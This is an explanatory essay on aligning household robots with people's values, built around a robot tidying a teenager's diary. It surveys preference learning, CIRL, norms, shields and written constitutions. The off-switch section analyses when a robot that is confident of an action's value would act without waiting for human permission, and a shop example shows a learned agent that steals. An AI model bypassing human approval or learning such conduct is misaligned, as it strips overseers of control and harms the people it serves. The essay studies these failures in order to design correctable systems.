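People often find it easier to choose between two behaviours than to score one. A robot or a program can show them two videos, one in which the robot clears the diary away and one in which it leaves the diary on the desk, and ask which they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, converts such choices into rewards. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, the chance that a person prefers A is

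P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose people prefer "leave the diary" nine times in ten. The odds are 9 to 1, and in this model the odds equal *e* to the power of the reward gap. The gap is therefore ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Share who prefer leaving the diary | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

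Only the difference between the two rewards matters, because adding 100 to both would not change any prediction. With many comparisons, a program can train a reward model, usually a neural network, to give scores that predict people's choices as well as possible. It can then train the robot on those scores. As Rong and Kleiman-Weiner recount, Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 for agents on simple tasks, and developers now use a similar method to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful.

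If people compare whole behaviours, the learned reward already covers both the chore and the intrusion, so nobody has to choose a weight. A designer who instead adds the learned score to the original task points as a value term has to choose a weight, w, for that term. Clearing the desk earns 2 more task points than leaving the diary alone, so if the learned score favours leaving it alone by 2.2, the robot will do so only if w exceeds about 0.91.

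The model also treats a consistent preference as a strong one. If 99 people in 100 prefer mugs to stand upright in the cupboard, the gap is 4.6, more than twice the gap for the diary, although most of them would surely mind a toppled mug less than an intrusion. A robot forced to choose between the two would protect the mug. Asking people to compare the diary and the mug directly would correct this, but somebody has to think of including that comparison.

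The number of comparisons needed is a practical obstacle, particularly for people who might benefit most from a household robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot preparing for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen, then expressed preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. Comparing every pair of settings in each context would have taken 153 choices. The researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41. At that rate, the full set would take almost two hours.

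The same people needed about four minutes to fill in a questionnaire and about six to give feedback in their own words, by speaking or typing, which they rated as much less demanding than the comparisons. A language model turned their comments into decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that set the robot's behaviour. An algorithm that selected the most informative pairs would need fewer comparisons than the exhaustive set Shankar and colleagues used, although they doubt that it would need few enough. They did not run the trees on a robot or compare them with behaviour learned from the other methods, so the study is good evidence about effort, but not about which method produces the best-behaved robot.

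Comparisons are also useful for checking an existing reward model. *Position* (2026), which argues that good reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour, converts people's scores for recorded attempts at a task into pairwise rankings, then counts how often a reward model ranks a pair the other way round. Data on bad behaviour matters because a model trained only on careful tidying has no examples from which to learn that reading someone's diary deserves a low score.

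### Inferring the reward from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. Its main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. The algorithm therefore needs a way to choose between the possible rewards.

One solution is to assign probabilities to the possible rewards. Suppose the robot watches the father tidy his daughter's room and leave her diary where it is, and the designer has allowed for only two rewards. If the father cares only about the chore, clearing the diary away is worth 10 points and leaving it is worth 8. If he also cares about her privacy, with a weight of 3, clearing it away loses 3 points and is worth 7, while leaving it is still worth 8. Many algorithms assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they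 choose an action with a probability proportional to *e* to the power of its reward. Under this assumption, a father who cared only about the chore would leave the diary about 12% of the time, and one who also cared about privacy would leave it about 73% of the time.

If the robot starts with the two possibilities at 50% each, one observation raises the probability that he cares about privacy to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 86%. A second raises it to about 97%. The calculation can only divide the probability between the rewards on the list, so if he hadn't noticed the diary, the robot would wrongly become just as confident that he cares about privacy.

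A few well-chosen demonstrations can settle simpler ambiguities. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot at the University of Texas at Austin that watched a person put a fork to the left of a plate. At first the robot could not tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that exact spot on the table, but new algorithms let it learn the pattern after a few demonstrations.

### When only the person knows the reward

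*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch people and copy their reward. The first is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make them coffee, not to want it for itself. Giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward easily solves this. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, and efficient behaviour is often hard to learn from. Someone teaching a newcomer to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

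They therefore describe the situation as a game for two players, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). At each step the human and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here *s* is the state, and a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. θ stands for what the human wants, which only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches the human. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to add a separate reward for teaching or learning.

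In the paper's example, a human first makes two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 points and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that took this as a sign of a clear preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 points, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04 points, but the robot learns to make 50 of each, which gains 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot were not there is, in general, not the best way to teach it.

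Finding the best pair of policies is difficult. The same paper reduces the problem to a well-known kind of planning under uncertainty, in which the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later made the calculation exponentially less complex and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Its simulated problems were still far smaller than those a robot would face in a home.

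### Why an uncertain robot asks

Uncertainty about the reward also gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a robot might book a woman an expensive hotel room. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 points to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0.

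If every value in that range is equally likely, asking is worth 18 points. There is a 60% chance that she would like the room, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and otherwise she says no and loses nothing. The gain from waiting for her decision is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to her, π(U) is the chance that she lets it go ahead, and E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. In this case Δ is 18 − 10, or 8. The robot gains by accepting a refusal because the refusal tells it that the booking would have been bad for her. If it treated her "no" as a random event, like a power cut, it would have no reason to wait for one.

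Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. But the game leaves out the time it takes to answer the robot's question. If the woman valued that time at more than 8 points, the robot would do better to book the room. A robot that has to ask about every object on a desk would soon take up that much of a person's time.

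Human error weakens the result further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an error-prone person with the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. In its simplest form, the person approves an action worth ln 9 points, or about 2.2, nine times in ten. A robot that is certain of this value expects 0.9 × 2.2, or about 1.98 points, from waiting and 2.2 from acting, so it acts without permission. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They add that this argument against an off switch would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability, which matters for the design of assistive robots. The protection depends on the robot staying unsure, so a robot that wrongly became certain about the diary would have no reason to wait for the person's approval.

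### Teaching on purpose

CIRL's original solution assumes that the human and the robot are both rational and can coordinate perfectly in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces this with a model from research on how people teach. The human is noisily rational and chooses actions partly for what the robot will infer from them. The robot interprets her actions on that assumption, as a listener works out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

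The idea has been demonstrated in a simulated kitchen, where a woman wants soup but the robot starts out thinking she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe draws the wrong conclusion. A robot that expects her to teach it through her actions reasons that she would have added the spinach to make her goal clear if she wanted salad, so she must want soup. She acts the same way with both robots, but only the second helps her finish the meal.

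In a test with four possible recipes and no real people, a simulated human taught and a robot interpreted the teaching. When the simulated human was fairly reliable, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% with standard inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage almost disappeared when the simulated human made many more mistakes, with success rates of 29% and 24%.

Residents do not always act to teach the robot. A father who walks past the diary may be late for work, but a robot that expects teaching could mistake this for a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with shared rewards, a robot that takes actions literally and a human who teaches do better than a robot that expects teaching and a human who does not teach. Designers who do not know whether the user will teach therefore have a reason to prefer the literal robot. *An Algorithmic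 Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires them to consider how the robot learns.

### Whether people trust a robot that adapts to them

Matching a robot's reward to its user could also affect whether people trust it. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested this with 24 University of Michigan students in a simulated military search, not a home. At each of 40 sites, a software agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the participant made the final decision. Sending the robot protected a soldier from injury but took about 15 seconds.

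The agent's reward was a weighted sum of health and time. One version kept its own weights and assumed that the participant shared them. A second used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the participant's weights from their choices, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third also learned the participant's weights, and adopted them as its own. Every participant completed a mission with each version, in varying order and without being told which one they had.

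| Average result | Does not learn | Learns but keeps its own weights | Adopts the participant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload score | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were statistically significant, but those in performance were not. Participants still thought they had performed better with the adaptive agent. Bhat and colleagues suggest that people had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same in every mission, while only the adaptive agent learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. The extra trust may therefore come largely from its recommendations matching their own choices. In a home, a parent who likes to read the diary might well trust a robot that had learned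 to bring it to him.

Simulations in the same paper suggest that mismatched weights damage trust when threats are common but hardly matter when threats are rare. When the agent and the simulated person were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their weights matched, because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome and most precautions looked unnecessary afterwards.

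*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) had used the same design with 12 engineering students. Participants again trusted the adaptive agent most, although its lead in average trust was significant only over the agent that did not learn. This adds little independent support because the research team and the task were the same. Neither study shows how people's trust in a robot that moves around their bedroom would develop over months.

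### Habits, mistakes and values

All these methods assume that people's behaviour reveals what they value, but it also reflects their habits and mistakes. If the father glances at the open diary nine times in ten when he tidies the room, a model that treats each glance as a choice scores reading the diary 2.2 points above leaving it alone. Leaving it alone had the same 2.2-point lead when nine people in ten preferred that.

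In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin asks what a machine should learn when it learns what somebody values. He distinguishes people's choices from their desires and beliefs about what is good, and all of these from the reward function that may drive learning in the brain. He argues that a set of values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person.

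A robot could try to get past habit by aiming at the brain's reward function, which is innate and gives rise to people's other values. Butlin thinks that a life high in this kind of reward would probably include food, good relationships and little suffering, and perhaps learning. But direct stimulation of the brain might also produce a lot of this reward without being good for anyone, and people may have several reward functions, or none. Butlin's examples of innate rewards include food, sex and some social interactions, but not privacy, so a robot that aimed at this reward function might miss what matters about the diary.

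Stuart Russell, who helped to develop both inverse reinforcement learning and CIRL, accepts much of the objection. He told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to reconstruct people's true preferences, which also change with time and mood. He replies that robots could learn *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how one's own preferences should be allowed to change. For example, a father might want the robot to help him stop prying. However, one of Russell's principles is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, so the robot would have to learn the father's wish to stop prying from the same muddled evidence as his habit of doing it.

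A more technical reply is to allow for human error in the model. Noisy rationality does this, and it works for occasional slips but not for habits, because a mistake that somebody repeats every day looks the same as a firm preference. Ranked demonstrations help more, though somebody has to rank them. Scott Niekum's group in Texas showed robots several demonstrations in order of quality, so that the algorithm could look for what improved from one to the next. Quanta Magazine reports that robots trained this way could do far better than the people who had demonstrated the task.

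The best reply may be to combine the channels, since they may not fail in the same way. A father who can't resist the diary might still prefer, when he compares two videos, the robot that leaves it shut. If his conduct and his stated choice conflict, the robot at least has a reason to ask him. The conflict doesn't establish which of the two expresses his values, so that part of the objection remains.

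### What real robots have learned from people

Recent work with physical robots deals mostly with preferences in the narrow sense. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) comes closest to the methods above. Twelve participants corrected a robot's planned movements in ordinary language, and the learned reward was updated after each correction, so the next movement they saw reflected all their corrections so far. A correction could fix the behaviour at once, but a change in the surroundings could then expose a new misunderstanding. The researchers then combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and report that the method had learned the user's reward by the end of the sequence. This final stage took place offline, and the participants did not teach the arm directly.

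Other systems store people's preferences without learning a reward. *CarryOn* (2026) keeps a user's preferences between conversations. When users changed their minds about a sandwich, a real robot arm followed the revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks. Kotapati and colleagues had 12 participants correct an arm as it packed objects into a container, either through a human expert who steered the arm or through a voice agent. The system stored each correction as a direction and distance from another object, and applied it again after the objects moved. The voice agent did about as well as the expert in two of three kinds of task, although more participants considered the expert reliable.

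Before the experiment, Kotapati and colleagues had identified five kinds of packing preference, including privacy, which covers things like objects and areas that the robot should leave alone. They tested protection, compactness and grouping instead, partly because these could be evaluated objectively. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robots, also omits privacy. Its 37 listed preferences include picking things up by the handle, keeping away from the stove and serving double portions. Researchers have also begun to examine users who disagree. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) simulates several users who want the same robot to take different routes.

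Most of these robots learned in laboratories from people who visited for an hour or two. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, August 2026) describes a planned study in conditions closer to ordinary life, and has no results yet. Nurses, therapists, relatives and others who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms over up to three visits to the Aware Home, a research house at the Georgia Institute of Technology. On the last visit the carers will choose the tasks themselves, so the study could show what they think a home robot most needs to learn.

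## Giving the robot explicit rules

A robot that learns values from people's behaviour gets bad evidence from a father who reads his daughter's diary every day, but his habit doesn't change a written rule. If a household rule forbids moving a diary without its owner's permission, the robot has to recognise a diary and keep track of whether the owner has agreed. It doesn't have to work out what the father values.

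The best argument for rules is that people can read, debate and check them. A family can read a norm about diaries before the robot arrives and argue about whether it should cover letters too. An engineer can check a set of norms for contradictions before anyone switches the robot on. If the diary turns up in the kitchen, the teenager can cite the norm, and the engineer can find out whether the robot lacked the rule, broke it or mistook the diary for another book. A learned reward model is much harder to examine, because what it has learned about diaries is spread over a very large number of network weights.

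### Norms instead of values

In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, Matthias Scheutz, who runs the Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts University, proposes the term "norm alignment" instead of "value alignment" because he thinks machines have no values. Opening an umbrella over his head during a meeting, he says, would clearly break a social norm without violating anyone's values. Graham (2018), in *Personal robots are coming into your home*, quotes him describing "value alignment" as "almost meaningless".

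Scheutz would start with the law and broad principles, such as not stealing and being polite, and have the robot learn local norms afterwards, rather than expect anyone to write down every norm. He has also patented a safeguard that copies the robot's software and tests a behaviour in simulation. If the copy fails the test, the system can override the real robot or shut it down.

The umbrella example shows that a norm can matter without any obvious value behind it. But a robot that followed only a family's own norms would have no reason to leave a diary alone if the family had never made a rule about diaries. Value alignment also doesn't require a machine to have values, since its behaviour only has to fit people's values. Norm alignment is better understood as a narrower goal that is easier to check.

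### What an inferred reward leaves out

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that inverse reinforcement learning cannot make a machine ethical by itself. One reason they give is that some norms depend on what happened earlier, while an ordinary reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Their counterexample has three states, like a kitchen, a bedroom and a hall between them. A robot carrying things between the two rooms should leave the hall for the room it didn't just come from. If the state records only that the robot is in the hall, any reward has a best policy that always goes from there to the same room. That policy is wrong half the time, and choosing at random does no better.

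Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tried an example closer to home care. A simulated robot had to care for an ill person if, and only if, the person's latest signal was consent. At each step, the person had a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. A program that obeyed this norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard algorithm inferred a reward from them. In each of 500 trials, the resulting policy did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps.

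This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The state included whether the robot had given care at the previous step, so the robot needed no other memory to obey the norm. It could have followed a signal when there was one and otherwise repeated its last action. A reward of one point for each such action would have made this the best policy. The algorithm could not find that reward because it assigned rewards only to the six possible states, not to the robot's actions in them. Because the signals were random, rewarding states alone favours either always giving care or never giving it, and each of these policies is wrong about half the time.

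The hall example is sound, but reward-learning researchers could simply add the missing history to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording everything wouldn't help, because the robot would never be in the same state twice. They accept that a network with memory could learn what to remember, but doubt that anyone could interpret it well enough for ethical use.

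This concession matters more now that reward models can learn from comparisons of whole videos. Such a model scores a sequence, so it can in principle penalise a robot for moving a diary after the owner has refused. Learned rewards can also handle some conflicts between norms. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combined several learned rewards in simulated delivery and emergency tasks and tuned the agent to different preferences. The claim that rewards cannot express such norms therefore holds only for the simplest kind of reward.

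The argument about accountability has held up better. Arnold and colleagues point out that people judge an action partly by its intention, the reasons for it, the norms involved and what the agent would have done otherwise. A robot asked why it is standing in a queue might describe how it learned to queue, explain that it wants a ticket or cite the norm that people wait their turn. A robot that only reproduces behaviour has no explicit norm that it can cite or that people can correct.

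Arnold and colleagues also describe a simulated shop where an agent can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The agent gains 60 points from getting the trinket and loses 100 if caught stealing. Buying therefore earns 30 points, and stealing earns 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Stealing earns more whenever that chance is below 30%, and a robot that learned from such an agent would learn to steal.

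A robot that inferred norms instead of rewards would have the same problem, but someone could read the resulting norm and delete it. Kasenberg and colleagues' method searches for short logical formulas that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. It worked reasonably well even where no norm existed. In many of 50 trials on a small grid, an agent following the inferred formula earned about as much reward as the reward-driven agent it had watched. But the search was slow, and the researchers expected it to take a long time to find the consent norm.

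### A shield for the diary

A norm that exists only on paper does not stop a robot arm. A shield does, by checking each proposed action against formal norms and blocking those that break them. Building one for the diary starts with a precise norm: the robot may not move the diary until the owner says yes, and a later no cancels the yes. Let *m* stand for moving the diary, *y* for a yes and *n* for a no. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, the norm is

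(¬m W y) ∧ G(n → (¬m W y))

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and G means "now and at every later step". The expression ¬m W y means that the robot doesn't move the diary until a yes arrives, and never moves it if none does.

A program then converts the formula into a *monitor*, which stores as much of the past as the norm requires. This one needs two states, locked and unlocked. It starts locked, a yes unlocks it, and a no locks it again. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a specification of which actions are allowed for each combination of observation and monitor state. At every step, the policy proposes an action and the shield checks whether it is allowed.

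| Step | Teenager | Monitor | Policy proposes | Shield | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent | Locked | Move the diary | Blocks | Takes a mug away |
| 2 | Says yes | Unlocked | Take another mug away | Allows | Takes the mug away |
| 3 | Silent | Unlocked | Put the diary in a drawer | Allows | Puts it in the drawer |
| 4 | Says no | Locked | Move the diary to a shelf | Blocks | Wipes the desk |

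At steps 1 and 3, the teenager is silent and the robot proposes moving the diary, but the outcomes differ because of the monitor's memory.

When a rule blocks an action, the robot needs a fallback. It can take the policy's next-best permitted action or hand control to a simpler safety controller. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) describes the second option as runtime assurance. The next-best action may not be the most considerate. For example, leaving the diary earns more task points than asking, so a robot forbidden to clear the diary leaves it and never asks, just as it did under a penalty for intrusion. To make the robot ask, the designer needs to add a norm that requires asking when a private object is in the way.

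A shield may also act too late. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes shields as stepping in only when a violation is imminent, but by then there may be no good option left. If the teenager withdraws her permission while the robot is holding the diary, the robot cannot put it down without moving it again. A shield that guaranteed compliance would have to stop the robot from ever picking the diary up, even with permission. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a less strict shield, which keeps a budget for the probability of a violation.

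### Norms that yield to other norms

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a *normative supervisor*, which tells a trained agent which norms are in force in its current situation. It uses defeasible deontic logic, where "deontic" means concerned with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and a "defeasible" rule gives way when a stronger one applies. For the spilled vase, a designer could write:

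r₁: diary ⇒ obligatory not to move it
r₂: diary and spreading water ⇒ obligatory to move it
r₂ > r₁

The last line gives r₂ priority. On a dry desk, only r₁ applies and the robot leaves the diary alone. When water spreads towards the diary, both rules apply, but r₂ defeats r₁, so the robot moves it. With a value term, the same rescue depended on whether the designer had chosen a weight of 3 or 4. A family could more easily discuss whether rescue should come before permission than which weight to choose.

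In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) put a theorem prover for this logic inside the agent's control loop. A supervisor translates the current state and the norms into logical statements, and the prover works out what follows from them. The agent then uses its existing policy to choose among the actions that comply, so changing the norms doesn't require retraining.

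Sometimes every available action breaks a rule, as when the teenager withdraws permission while the robot is holding her diary. The supervisor must then find the least bad violation. For similar choices, *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) gives each norm a weight, and the agent minimises the total weight of its violations. If moving the diary without permission has a weight of 5 and holding on to it against the owner's wishes has a weight of 8, the robot puts it down. "Doxastic" means concerned with belief, and in this logic a norm can depend on what the agent believes, for example that a notebook is a diary.

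The weights bring back some of the problem with value terms, because someone has to decide that one norm gets a weight of 8 and another a 5. But the robot uses the weights only to compare norms with each other, so multiplying the task points by ten would not change its choice.

The supervisor can also shape training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the supervisor's conclusions to decide when to punish a learning agent, so the method combines norms with reward. However, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni say in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that integrating these logics into learning agents effectively and efficiently is an open problem.

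### A rule learned from ethicists

One of the best-known robots with an explicit ethical rule did not get that rule from a programmer. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, wanted a care robot to decide whether to accept a patient's refusal of medicine, remind the patient again or notify a doctor. Graham writes that they first tried a utilitarian program, which looks for the greatest net good, and then turned to the Scottish philosopher David Ross. Ross held that people have several basic duties, which can conflict and have no fixed ranking.

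The Andersons used three duties: to minimise harm, to maximise good and to respect the patient's autonomy. They treated each action as satisfying or violating each duty to some degree, which a program can record as a positive or negative number. The program compares these numbers across cases that ethicists have judged and searches for a principle that agrees with the verdicts.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. They run from −2, a serious violation, to +2, full satisfaction.

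| Refused medicine | Accept refusal: harm, good, autonomy | Notify doctor: harm, good, autonomy | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | 0, −1, +2 | 0, +1, −2 | Accept |
| Heart medicine, long overdue | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −2 | Notify |
| Painkiller | −1, −1, +2 | +1, +1, −2 | Not yet asked |

On the duty to minimise harm, notifying the doctor scores no better than accepting in the vitamin case and 4 points better in the heart case. Both verdicts fit a principle of notifying whenever the difference is at least 1, but they also fit a principle of notifying only when it is at least 4. In the painkiller case the difference is 2, so the two principles give different answers and the ethicist has to judge that case too. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

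The Andersons' rule was therefore learned from human judgements, as a reward model is, but people can read the rule, and the judgements come from ethicists. Susan Anderson prefers ethicists as teachers because, she says, the record of ordinary people's behaviour is "pretty bad". Learning from ethicists avoids copying the habits of a father who pries, but it takes the decision away from his family.

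The Andersons worked with the roboticist Vincent Berenz to put the program into NAO, a humanoid just under 60 centimetres tall, and called it the world's first ethical robot. They later expanded the list to seven duties, including keeping commitments, preventing immobility and staying ready to help, for instance by recharging. The list doesn't include privacy. Michael Anderson concluded that "machine learning worked", but he was judging his own system, so this isn't strong evidence of how the robot would behave with patients.

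### Norms that nobody listed

Even seven duties leave things out, and a household's list of norms will leave out more. Arnold and colleagues accept that nobody can hard-code all of morality. Writing norms for categories partly solves this. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes regulative norms, the kind discussed so far, from constitutive norms, which establish what counts as what. If a constitutive norm counts diaries, bank statements and opened letters as private papers, one prohibition covers them all. It wouldn't cover a pregnancy test in the bathroom bin, which would need another definition.

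A robot's language model might also supply unwritten norms. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested this with 9,000 short written scenes. In a typical scene, someone asks for "the mug" when both clean and dirty mugs are nearby. The right choice is a clean mug if the person is serving drinks and a dirty one if they are washing up. Twelve models chose correctly about 44% of the time on average. When the researchers included a list of the relevant norms, the average rose to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1, the best model, went from 59.6% to 99.6%.

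This is good evidence for stating norms explicitly, at least with models from 2024 and 2025, though newer models may need less help. But the list always contained the norm needed for the scene, so the test shows that models can apply a norm they are given without showing whether a family's list would be complete. People did not agree perfectly either. In the 51 human-tested scenes that the researchers expanded into the full set, 31% to 65% of people's answers, depending on the norm, picked only the expected object. The scenes covered dirt, hazards, decorative items and things in use, but not privacy.

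### When the robot misreads the scene

A complete and consistent list of rules still fails if the robot does not recognise that a rule applies. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured this with a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid whose central cell was normally forbidden. The arm used a learned model to predict from camera images where each push would leave the cube. A prover for defeasible deontic logic worked out which rules applied. Several versions of the planner used this result in different ways, and each version made 400 runs.

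| Treatment of the rules | Reached the goal | Kept out of forbidden cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 99.8% | 11% |
| Treats a violation as a cost | 95.8% | 45% |
| Discards plans predicted to break them | 66.2% | 64.7% |

The version in the middle row works much like a value term, because the planner breaks a rule when doing so gains the cube enough progress. With the penalties used here, it obeyed the rules less often than the strict version but finished the task far more often. The strict version failed so many runs partly because entering the centre illegally turned a sign red. The rules then both permitted and forbade the centre, and another rule made the robot freeze until the conflict ended. Stopping when rules conflict is safe in a grid, but would be a poor response to water spreading across a desk.

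The strict version kept out of forbidden cells 93% of the time when Waldner and colleagues gave it the cube's true position, so most of its failures had come from errors in perception. Its predictions of the cube's position were off by an average of 3.1 centimetres, almost a quarter of a cell. The errors also triggered duties that did not apply. One rule required the robot to remove the cube from the centre if it had entered illegally, but in 68 of the 129 cases where this duty arose, the cube was not in the centre. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. A household robot could use a similar margin by treating any handwritten notebook as a diary, although it would then interrupt people more often.

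The rule was also ambiguous. "Keep out of the centre" could apply to the cube's centre or to any part of it, and to its final position or its whole path. For the same strict runs, compliance with this rule ranged from 65.5% to 97.8% depending on the interpretation. It is similarly unclear whether a robot banned from moving a diary would break the rule by nudging it while lifting a mug.

The system logged each rule that fired and the facts behind it, so the researchers could tell whether these failures came from errors of perception or errors of reasoning. They could also add a rule during a run. In 152 runs, the cube was in the centre when a new rule required it to return to its starting cell. In 112 of those runs, it had been permitted to be there until the change cancelled the permission. Because of the repair duty, the cube was out of the centre by the next step in 75% of the 152 runs.

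### Language models that write the formulas

Waldner and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, which takes expertise that few households have. Other recent projects use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data, to do some of this work. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of household robots run by such models, has a language model translate ordinary safety requirements into temporal logic. The translation prompt allows ten object states, including open, dirty and plugged in. These states suit a requirement about a stove, but none of them marks an object as private.

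In *LogicGuard* (2025), a language model reviews what a robot has done and proposes temporal-logic laws for its future behaviour. The model is instructed to propose laws that improve efficiency, prevent common mistakes and help the robot finish the task, so the laws serve the same aims as the task reward.

*EvoPlan* (2026) learns unstated norms from unlabelled records of earlier robot operations and imposes them as formal constraints on a language-model planner. A robot told to drive to the cafeteria would also have to stop at red lights and keep its distance from pedestrians. Because the records have no labels, the method has to assume that past behaviour was mostly acceptable. Records from a home where the robot had always moved the diary could therefore produce a formal norm that permits this, although someone could at least read the norm and change it.

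## Giving the robot a written constitution

A language model that can translate a household rule into temporal logic can also read the rule in its original words. Written constitutions depend on this ability. Designers either put a constitution's principles in the planner's prompt or use them to train the planner.

The best argument for ordinary language is that it covers more than formal norms do. A formal norm about diaries applies only to objects that somebody has defined as diaries or private papers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes using AI models to write constitutions for robots at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One of these constitutions includes the rule "I should respect the privacy and property of others". A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can apply this rule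 to a diary, a bank statement or a pregnancy test in the bathroom bin, even though nobody listed them.

A constitution in a prompt is also easy to change. If a family doesn't want the robot to touch the post, somebody can add a line saying so, and the planner will receive it with the next request. Giving robots rules in plain English became practical only recently. In 2009, as Sermanet and colleagues recall, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into real machines. They asked "how the heck do you program that?" because the laws were in English.

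Sermanet and colleagues think written rules are useful, even though a model that understands privacy well enough to apply a rule about it may not seem to need the rule. They argue that models differ in what they know, and that the small, fast ones that suit robots may lack the necessary knowledge. A shared text also gives people something to review and lets the robot cite the rule behind a refusal. Sermanet and colleagues would want agreed principles even if these did not improve a model's judgement.

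### A constitution that the planner reads

In the simplest arrangement, a program puts the whole constitution in front of every request to the planner. Sermanet and colleagues used this method to check instructions. They gave the model the constitution, an image, a short description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. If it did, the model also gave a reason, the number of the rule and a better instruction. In one example, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model used in most of the tests, cited a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

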